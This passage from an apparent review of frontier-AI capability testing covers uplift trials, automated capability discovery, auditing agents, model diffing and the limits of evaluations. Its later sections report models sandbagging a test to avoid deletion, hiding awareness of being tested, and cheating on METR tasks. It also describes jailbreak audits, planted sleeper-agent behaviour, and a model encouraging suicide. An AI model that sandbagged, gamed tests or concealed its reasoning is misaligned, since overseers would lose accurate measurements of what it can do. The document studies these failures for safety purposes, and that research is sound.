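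The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with frontier models. Zhang and colleagues' participants also used several of these models. Participants in the laboratory trial spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but staff gave them no technical help. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

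Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people worse, and the trial found no significant effect on any single task either. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, notes that the virus in the study is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Most novices therefore failed at a task that was probably easier than the one it was meant to represent.

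So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The true effect could therefore be a moderate hindrance or more than a doubling.

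Participants with AI models did get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. The results are therefore weak support for the claim that the models were useless to novices, and stronger evidence against a large effect on finishing the work. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, about five times the share that did.

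Part of the explanation seems to be that novices could not tell when a model was wrong. On one task that required a lot of planning, the models often recommended unsuitable materials, and participants who used the models chose the right materials no more often than the internet group did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches things that are hard to put into text. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem even in computer-based work, where the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help.

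The AI Security Institute is more positive about laboratory help. It reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks using a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship on the only task with enough successes to test for one. The institute has not given success rates for these studies or for a comparison group, so its claim is weaker evidence about uplift than the published trial.

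Amazon found a similar gap between the quality of a model's advice and what people gained from it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group used the model from the start, another never used it, and a third wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. This design separates help with starting a plan from help with improving one. Plans written with the model sometimes contained expert-quality instructions, yet the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A test of the instructions alone would have raised concern in areas where the trial confirmed no uplift. However, the trial graded only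 written plans, and Amazon was testing its own model.

The evidence that AI helps people carry out cyberattacks is mixed. The AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly insignificant uplift on three complete attack chains. Almost nobody could finish the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Novices got the most help on the first questions, an effect that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift.

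Onboarding uplift could increase the number of people who attempt an attack. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If a model made twice as many people try, and made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes would be 2.8 times as high. A trial that recruits a fixed number of participants and pays them to attend can measure only the change in the chance of success.

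### Whether cheap tests can replace most trials

The most practical objection to uplift trials is that they take too long. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Two new models came out during the trial and the organisers gave participants access to both, so the group with models did not have the same help throughout. RAND published its results four months after its trial ended, and by then better models were available. If a developer waited for a new trial before each release, its model would already be becoming outdated when it decided whether to release it.

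The Frontier Model Forum suggests using data from threat simulations to set the cut-offs for bottleneck assessments. For example, suppose a trial finds little uplift from a model that scores 60% on a set of laboratory questions. A later model that scores 55% under the same conditions probably gives little uplift too, so the developer can skip a new trial. A model that scores 80% needs further testing. After several trials with models of different strengths, the developer could estimate how much uplift usually goes with each score.

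The trials so far are enough for only the first part of this. Hong and colleagues let participants switch between models from three companies, so their result cannot be tied to a single model or score. It also shows a level of AI capability at which uplift was probably modest, but not the level at which a larger effect begins. The models in the trial had already outperformed experts on some biology tests, so passing an expert cut-off is a poor guide to how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

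Measuring the rest of the scale would take large trials. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a trial needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate (by a standard approximation, with a one-sided 5% test). That is more than three times the size of the largest trial so far. Trials with about ten participants, the size of earlier laboratory pilots, would be much cheaper but could detect only very large effects.

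A more promising use of trials is to find out where people get stuck. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future measurement focus on key bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. A developer could take the steps that participants failed even with a model's help, build an inexpensive test for each, and run those tests on every new release. Trials would also correct some expert guesses about which steps are hard. Hong and colleagues had expected one of their tasks to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

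Even a well-calibrated test would need rechecking over time, because people are likely to get better at using models and the comparison group will change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use AI tools after hours, so a group "without AI" may still get help from it. Measured uplift would then shrink even though the model was just as useful.

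Updating the comparison to include the latest AI tools can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of five successive models raised the success rate by 30% over the tools available before it, none might look alarming alone, but together they would make success 3.7 times as likely. A registry that measures uplift therefore needs a baseline with a fixed date, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, even if it also records how much uplift each model adds over its predecessor.

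### An entry that names an actor and an obstacle

Amazon's study is a useful template for a registry entry because Gupta and colleagues defined the actor, the scope of the attack and the comparison group before testing. For most of the weapons studied, participants had to have taken at least one college course in a relevant subject without finishing a degree in it. Every scenario had to involve an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties. The table applies the same approach to an invented entry on laboratory help.

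| Field | Entry for a skill | Entry for an actor and an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answers questions about failed experiments | Helps a novice finish laboratory work that most novices fail to finish |
| Actor | Not stated | Someone with one relevant college course, no degree and a modest budget |
| Obstacle | Not stated | Lack of practical laboratory skill |
| Comparison | Experts answering the same questions | Similar people using the internet without AI |
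| Test | A set of written questions | The written questions, then a trial on a safe task if the model scores higher than those in the last trial |
| Result | One score | Success rates for both groups, with the uncertainty |
| Remaining constraints | Not stated | Obtaining materials and equipment, and avoiding detection |

The longer entry would make it easier to choose a response. If the remaining obstacle is obtaining materials, a government can make that harder by requiring suppliers to screen orders, which Musheno recommends for synthetic DNA. The entry would also need updating when the obstacle changed for reasons unrelated to the model. For instance, cheap automated laboratories could make a novice's lack of practical skill matter much less, and a model that was fairly harmless a year earlier could become dangerous even if its test scores stayed the same.

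This approach produces many more entries, because a novice, a trained biologist and a state programme face different obstacles to the same harm. Developers will probably test the actors who are easiest to recruit. Hong and colleagues, for example, studied mostly undergraduates, so their results are little evidence of how much a model would help an experienced virologist. If a registry included only the novice entry, readers could easily assume that a reassuring result for novices applied to the model in general.

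Uplift is also a poor measure when the model does most of the work. People in RAND's trial rarely finished a difficult attack with 2025 AI models, but Claude Mythos Preview has since completed the institute's simulated network takeover without human help after the initial instruction. Musheno accepts that the actor in an entry may be the model itself, and describes the break-in at Hugging Face as a case in which models climbed much of the ladder on their own. An entry whose actor is a model can still name the obstacle and the harm, but the test has to measure what the model can do alone, as the institute's cyber ranges do.

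## The case for searching without a list

A list can only include harms that someone has thought of, even if each entry names an actor, an obstacle and a harm. This is the main reason to search without a list as well. For example, a model that could work out who wrote an anonymous message would help a government hunting for a whistleblower, but none of the three company lists compared earlier has a main entry for this skill. A test designed for something else would probably not reveal it either.

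People often discover what a new model can do by trying whatever comes to mind. Public red-teaming competitions, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, do this on a larger scale. But people are slow and need pay or another reason to take part. In an open-ended search, a second model does most of the exploring. It generates its own tasks and can try thousands of them for a few hundred dollars.

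### How Automated Capability Discovery works

Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) is probably the clearest example of such a search. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, give one model the role of "scientist", which invents tasks, and another the role of "subject", which attempts them. One model can fill both roles. The method repeats four steps:

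1. The scientist reads some examples from an archive of earlier tasks. The archive starts with trivial ones, such as repeating the words "Hello, world!".
2. It proposes a new "task family", a short computer program that contains two related tasks, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. The scientist can revise the proposal over up to five rounds, and sees how the subject did on it so that it can adjust the difficulty.
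3. Software finds the five families in the archive whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the new one. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares them and decides whether the proposal is "interestingly new". If it isn't, the program discards it.
4. The subject attempts the tasks five times, reasoning step by step, and needs a success rate of at least 60% to pass. Code checks any answer that is simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The family then goes into the archive, whether the subject passed or failed.

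After the last round, clustering software groups families with similar descriptions, and GPT-4o names each group. Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds for each of three pairs of models.

| Scientist | Subject | New task families | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each family it kept. It found some odd failures. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It also solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, which Lu and colleagues counted as a surprising success because they could not find that version online. But most of the clues come from a well-known older puzzle, so the model's memory may have helped.

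Lu and colleagues checked the automated scoring by paying people to review tasks from the first run. The reviewers, who had used language models before, considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers agreed fairly well with the automated ones, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This score combines the share of answers accepted by the software that the reviewers considered correct with the share of answers the reviewers considered correct that the software accepted.

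Agreement was worse on tasks people rated very difficult. In the reviewers' judgement, the subject's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder, but the automated success rate hardly changed. This is a serious problem when searching for dangerous capabilities, which are likely to involve hard tasks. A search could report many impressive skills that the subject doesn't have.

These runs were also unlikely to find a major danger. The subject had to answer in a single text reply of at most 1,000 tokens, whereas the AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for its simulated network attack. The 25 groups in the first run included recipes, jokes and legal contracts, but none was about hacking or weapons. The runs are therefore good evidence that a model can invent a wide variety of valid tasks, but weak evidence that it can find dangerous ones. Lu and colleagues recommend using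 ACD to supplement existing safety tests.

A search can still be useful to people who keep fixed lists. Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the 1,330 families from the first run, with the same instructions and scoring, so they could compare it directly with GPT-4o. They also found that three shorter runs with the same models produced similar collections of tasks, which they call a "capability signature". "Signature" has a different meaning here than in a registry, because nobody had linked the results to a harm.

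### Choosing what to test next

ACD looks for new tasks, but a tester may learn little from a new task if the result is easy to predict. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) try to choose the most informative tests first. Their scientist model divided mathematics into 78 capabilities, such as solving differential equations, and wrote 8,529 tasks to test them. Software then mapped the capabilities, placing similar ones close together.

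The program starts by testing two randomly chosen capabilities. It uses those scores to predict the score for every other capability and calculates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests whichever capability would most reduce the total uncertainty, updates its predictions, and repeats. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini, this rule reduced uncertainty faster than always testing the capability with the most uncertain prediction, though prediction errors fell at a similar rate under both rules.

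The tasks were mostly sound. In a hand check of 180, eight had wrong solutions. Automated verification had caught seven of those but had also rejected 14 that were correct.

This method saves money, but it is less suited to finding surprises. The program chose from 78 capabilities fixed at the start, so it was searching a long list. Its predictions also rely on the assumption that a model has similar scores on similar capabilities, which would lead the program to overlook a dangerous skill if the model lacked similar skills. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a different selection rule for finding what a model is best at, which would probably be more useful for safety testing. They also plan to let the program generate new capabilities as it runs.

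Other successors have kept more of the original design. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses much of ACD's instructions to the scientist in a system where tasks and models evolve together.

Automated auditors, which are models that question another model over many turns and adapt to its answers, can run a longer investigation. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), testers used auditing agents on Claude Opus 4 before its release to look for deception and hidden goals. The paper also describes Petri, a tool in which the auditor tests a researcher's suspicion by inventing a scenario and simulating any software the other model tries to use.

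A Petri audit is therefore only partly open-ended. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) includes the instructions for an audit of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A researcher names the failure, and the auditor has to invent a new disguise for a harmful request, such as a role-play or a claim of authority. A judge model then scores the response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 10 (concrete help). An audit like this can find new ways to elicit a dangerous behavior that someone has already listed.

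Some audits begin with less direction. In one run that Anthropic published, an agent spent hundreds of turns cataloguing a model's behaviour, searching its training data for the source, testing other explanations and then surveying the major fields of knowledge. In its notes, the agent mentioned invented historical events from 2024 and references to studies that do not exist.

It is hard to know how much an auditor has missed unless someone has hidden something for it to find. *AuditBench* (2026) plants behaviours in models and trains the models not to reveal them. The instructions for preparing the training data are to rewrite any reply that even hints at the planted behaviour.

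In a related exercise, *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) induced ten categories of hidden intention in ordinary models and found that current detection methods were unreliable in open-world settings, even under favourable conditions. Detection is hard partly because the behaviours may be rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations will be harmful. Testers would have to read more than fifty harmless conversations for each harmful one, or build a much more precise detector.

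### Comparing a new model with an old one

Testers can also search without a list by comparing a new model with its predecessor, or with another model they already understand, and investigating the differences. This is called *model diffing*. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) takes its name from the programs that show software developers which lines of code have changed. The simplest method is to give both models the same prompts and ask a third model to describe how their answers differ. Researchers can also compare what happens inside the models.

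The internal comparison relies on *features*, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as a country or a refusal. A tool called a crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find features that the models share, because these help reconstruct the activity of both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this by reserving parts of the dictionary for features that only one model can use.

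The researchers first compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using a dictionary of 131,072 features and 100 million pairs of matching tokens. One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening this feature made Qwen's answers more like propaganda, while weakening it led the model to give a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, a subject it normally refused to discuss. Across 30 prompts, the feature had a strong effect on Qwen and almost none on Llama.

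Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features. Their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, revealed a feature they had not known about, which controlled whether GPT-OSS refused requests on copyright grounds. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Model diffing can therefore find an unlisted behaviour, though this one was not very dangerous.

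A single comparison can easily miss a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama–Qwen dictionary three times from different random starting points. The broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared only twice. If that rate held and the runs were independent, three runs would have about a 96% chance of finding such a feature at least once. Testers should therefore repeat the comparison, though three runs are too few to estimate the rate well.

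Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend the method as a first screen, followed by experiments on the features that look worrying. Exclusive features are also a problem for a registry of capabilities because they show that a model represents something differently, not that it can do something the other model can't. Two models could be equally good at finding software flaws and represent the skill in different ways.

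In early experiments, the method also had trouble comparing models as closely related as a base model and a further-trained version of it, a comparison developers will often want to make. Other techniques are designed for this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves marks in its internal activity from which researchers can identify the subject. An earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of AI models, isolated features linked to "sleeper agent" behaviour that researchers had deliberately planted.

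*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) links changes in a model's behaviour to the training examples that may have caused them. It measures how the model's internal response to a random sample of real user prompts changed during training, then compares that change with the effect of each training example. Grouping the matches revealed changes in formatting, longer answers, appropriate refusals and a set of contaminated training examples. The search didn't require a list of behaviours to look for, though someone still had to decide which groups mattered.

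### Estimating what a search has missed

A tester who has run one of these searches for a week needs to know whether to continue. The Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a simple estimate. The chance that the next finding is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of findings:

P(new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

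If a search has produced 200 findings, and 30 kinds have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next finding is of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%. To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 200 findings at random. The chance that its kind is missing from the other 199 is 30/200, because 30 of the findings are the only one of their kind.

At 15%, the search is probably worth continuing. If the tester reaches 1,000 findings and only 10 kinds have appeared once, the estimate falls to 1%, and the money might do more good elsewhere. The rule does not measure how serious the next kind will be, so even 1% could be too high if the tester is looking for something catastrophic.

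The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. In the first ACD run, the rule gives an estimate of zero because the smallest of the 25 groups contained 19 task families. But Lu and colleagues had set the clustering software to form groups of at least 16, so it could not have produced a group of one. Yet about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still interestingly new after 5,000 rounds. A tester who wants to use the rule should sort findings into kinds without a minimum size, and count them before a novelty filter removes the repeats.

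A more fundamental limitation is that the rule estimates what the same search would find next, not what the subject can do. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it proposed tasks in many of the same areas, but also in some that GPT-4o had not reached, such as biology inspired by quantum physics and languages for imaginary species. If GPT-4o would never propose a certain kind of task, that kind can't appear in its findings, and the estimate could fall to zero while the whole area remained untested.

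For dangerous capabilities, the gaps are unlikely to be random. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model acting as scientist may avoid tasks about pathogens or computer intrusion. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditors asked to test for explicit misuse either refuse or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour, which makes estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic. It proposes an auditor that plays a malicious user. A low Good–Turing estimate from an auditor that refuses would add to the false reassurance, because it would look like a measurement.

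Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models, which also provides a second way to estimate how many kinds of capability are missing. Suppose one scientist finds 100 kinds, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second scientist found 40% of what the first one found. If the two searches are independent, it probably found about 40% of all kinds, which implies a total of about 200. Together the two lists contain 140, so about 60 are still missing. But two models with similar training are likely to miss the same things, which would make this estimate too low.

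### Curiosities and dangers

The objection that open-ended search produces many curiosities and few dangers is largely right. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a list that volunteers can add to, includes the fondness of several GPT-5 models for mentioning goblins. In Lu and colleagues' survey, people found the subject model's success or failure surprising on about 37% of tasks, far too many for surprise to be a useful filter. The researchers then asked the model to predict which results people would find surprising, but its choices did not match theirs, so the researchers picked the examples by hand.

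The most worrying findings come from *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour from six models whose weights anyone can download. Chowdhury and colleagues searched by gradually changing prompts to bring out a behaviour and by testing very large numbers of prompts. One model unexpectedly answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. Another encouraged a user to commit suicide to spare their family the cost of medical care.

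The second finding is clearly dangerous but only partly new. Chowdhury and colleagues were already looking for harm to users, and their search found a situation that triggered it. It also shows a propensity rather than a new capability, since nobody doubted that the model could write such a reply. In their searches, Lu, Afkanpour, Jiralerspong, Chowdhury and their colleagues reported no new capability that could plausibly cause harm on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

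This weakens the case for searching without a list, but it isn't strong evidence that there is nothing to find. The searches mostly used short text tasks, and several of the models were small or are now old. A fairer trial would give a capable scientist, without the usual refusals, a secure computer network and enough time to try long tasks. Such a search would be more expensive and would need careful containment.

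If a search did find something, testers would have to judge its danger without a registry entry to consult. One option is to rank the findings, as Chowdhury and colleagues did. They had a judge model assess how surprising or potentially dangerous each finding was, then converted the results into Elo scores, the type of rating used in chess. The ranking helps reviewers decide what to read first, but the top findings could still be harmless. It also mixes surprise with danger, so a strange but harmless reply might rank above an unsurprising one that explains how to hurt someone.

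The judge needs precise instructions too. An early version of the self-harm judge for WeirdChat counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. People repeatedly reviewed and labelled transcripts, and a model revised the instructions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the labels.

A severity scale is closer to what a registry needs. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, assess whether ChatGPT was at fault, and score the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. The problems included code that deleted a user's data after an ambiguous request. In a separate test set, GPT-5's scores were closer to those of human experts than two older models' scores were, so this kind of judgement may continue to improve. But the method depends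 on conversations with real users, so its findings, like other discoveries from real incidents, come too late for the decision to release the model.

Testers can also define danger broadly enough to cover cases nobody has foreseen. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate computers, looks for unsafe actions that arise from ordinary instructions and go against what the user wanted. A model then sorts the cases into categories by trigger. A registry could add these categories as entries. However, the definition would not cover cases where a malicious user gets exactly what they asked for.

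Testers could assess a new capability with the questions that supporters of lists and uplift trials already use. If a search found that a model could identify anonymous authors, testers would ask who would want to do this, what currently stops them, how much the model helps and how many people could be hurt. The capability might well fall short of Karnofsky's threshold of $10 billion in damage, but a government that protects witnesses or dissidents could still have good reason to add it to its own list.

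## The case that a test cannot show a capability is absent

A model that fails a test for a listed capability may still have that capability. Taking over a practice network shows that a model can do so, but a failure shows only that this attempt didn't work, and another with better tools or a bigger budget might succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

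A formula makes the argument more precise. Let S(e) be the model's score with elicitation method e, which covers the prompt, the tools, any further training and the budget. The model's capability C is the highest score that any possible method would produce:

C = max S(e), over all possible methods e

Testers can try only some of these methods, so their best score, leaving luck and cheating aside, is at most C. Nobody has a general procedure for recognising the best method, so testers can't calculate how far below C their score is.

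A model's failure on a test can still be useful evidence that it lacks a capability. Suppose a developer gives its model a 20% chance of having a dangerous skill, and the test misses 30% of models with the skill but never flags one without it. If the model fails the test, the chance drops to about 7%. If the test instead misses 90% of models with the skill, the chance drops only to about 18%. Barnett and Thiergart claim only that a failure is not strong evidence on its own, so much of the disagreement is about how often tests miss capable models.

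### The premises behind a reassuring result

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the premises a developer needs before it can treat a model's failure on a test as a sign of safety. The table gives the three premises for a model that already exists and says whether Barnett and Thiergart think anyone could defend each one.

| Premise | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
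|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly, with help from outside experts | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people don't |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one | Possibly, if testers know the field as well as attackers do | Unclear how |
| Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Possibly, if testers have access that attackers lack | Unclear how |

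Testing for misuse is more promising because testers don't have to find C; they only have to get more out of the model than attackers can. A developer can give testers a version without safety training and let them train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage disappears if anyone can download the model's weights, or if a foreign intelligence service steals them. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, and that the tests then in use fell short of what was possible.

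If the model itself is the attacker, human skill at eliciting its abilities is no longer the right standard, because the model might be better at using them than any tester is at drawing them out.

Predictions about future models need seven premises. Three repeat the premises in the table, but for future threats and precursor capabilities. The other four are that the precursors are necessary, that they appear long enough before the danger, that testers track every input that makes models better, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to track these inputs, but they see no rigorous way at present to justify the claims about necessity and warning time. Forecasters also have no track record. Even a good test of today's model therefore provides little evidence about the next one.

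They want regulators to make developers publish their premises and defend them to outside experts, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. They also think many of the premises can't be justified yet, so a strict version of this rule would probably stop frontier development immediately. Publishing the premises would be useful even without the rule, because readers could see which one a reassuring result depends on.

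### Weak elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart's main example of weak elicitation is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. In the original test, the model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it succeeded on 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

That was in 2024, but the AI Security Institute measured a more recent gap in *More compute, more capability*. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Models solved around 8% of the tasks in this suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million.

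A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks first. The institute found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly as a power of the time a person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Newer models also gain more from a bigger budget than older ones. For models from the past year, the estimated trend in cyber capability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so tests with a small budget can understate both ability and progress.

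The larger figures are lower bounds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests behind them, which gave up to 12 models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget on seven benchmarks. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, such as letting a model summarise its earlier work and try again, and did not tune the tools to each benchmark. In the cyber tests, the software reported to the model whether it had succeeded. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since an intruder usually finds out whether a break-in worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may get no such signal for weeks.

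More computing power does not always raise scores. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. A flat curve is probably the best sign testers have that more of the same effort would not help. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten a curve, and a different method might raise it again.

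### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Testers can miss a capability through weak elicitation, but a model can also hide one deliberately, which is called sandbagging. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note. According to the note, developers would delete models that scored highly. The model worked out all the correct answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag without being told to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests, few of which come with such an obvious reason to fail.

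Without a note, a model would first have to notice that it was in a test. The best models are already fairly good at this when someone asks them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Part of the difference between models may come from the choice of records, because ratings of real-use records depended noticeably on which model had written them, and Li and colleagues only partly corrected for this.

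A model that can recognise a test when asked may not raise the possibility unprompted, and estimates of how often models raise it vary widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend.

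A low rate of disclosed awareness is not very reassuring either. According to O'Brien, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who counted only what the model wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers.

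Models' awareness of being tested has already affected tests of propensity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness also limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra show. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

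There is much less evidence that models hide dangerous skills in capability tests. To hide one, a model would also have to identify which skill the tester was looking for. Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, but was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of the samples where it did so. This is only mildly reassuring, because newer models will probably guess better.

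### Cheating

A model can also cheat by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules to get a better score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, meaning how long a task takes a skilled person if the model completes it in half of its attempts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Its estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

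| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting the model's cheating attempts as failures understates its ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, by the standard method, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

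Cheating also weakens the lower-bound argument's claim that a success proves a capability, since this holds only if the model did the task the tester had in mind. Someone testing for automated AI research should not count a stolen answer as research. But if the registry entry is about breaking into computer systems, a model's ability to get round the test's defences may be relevant evidence.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it rested partly on scores that OpenAI supplied. METR was also encouraged that people had caught the model misbehaving, since this suggested that they would catch worse behavior. METR said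 that if later models misbehaved much less, it might worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

### Further training to bring out hidden ability

The most direct way to check for sandbagging is to train the model on the test task and see whether its score jumps. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using a contest between two teams. One team built five models and secretly trained two of them to underperform on some tests. The other team had to identify those two.

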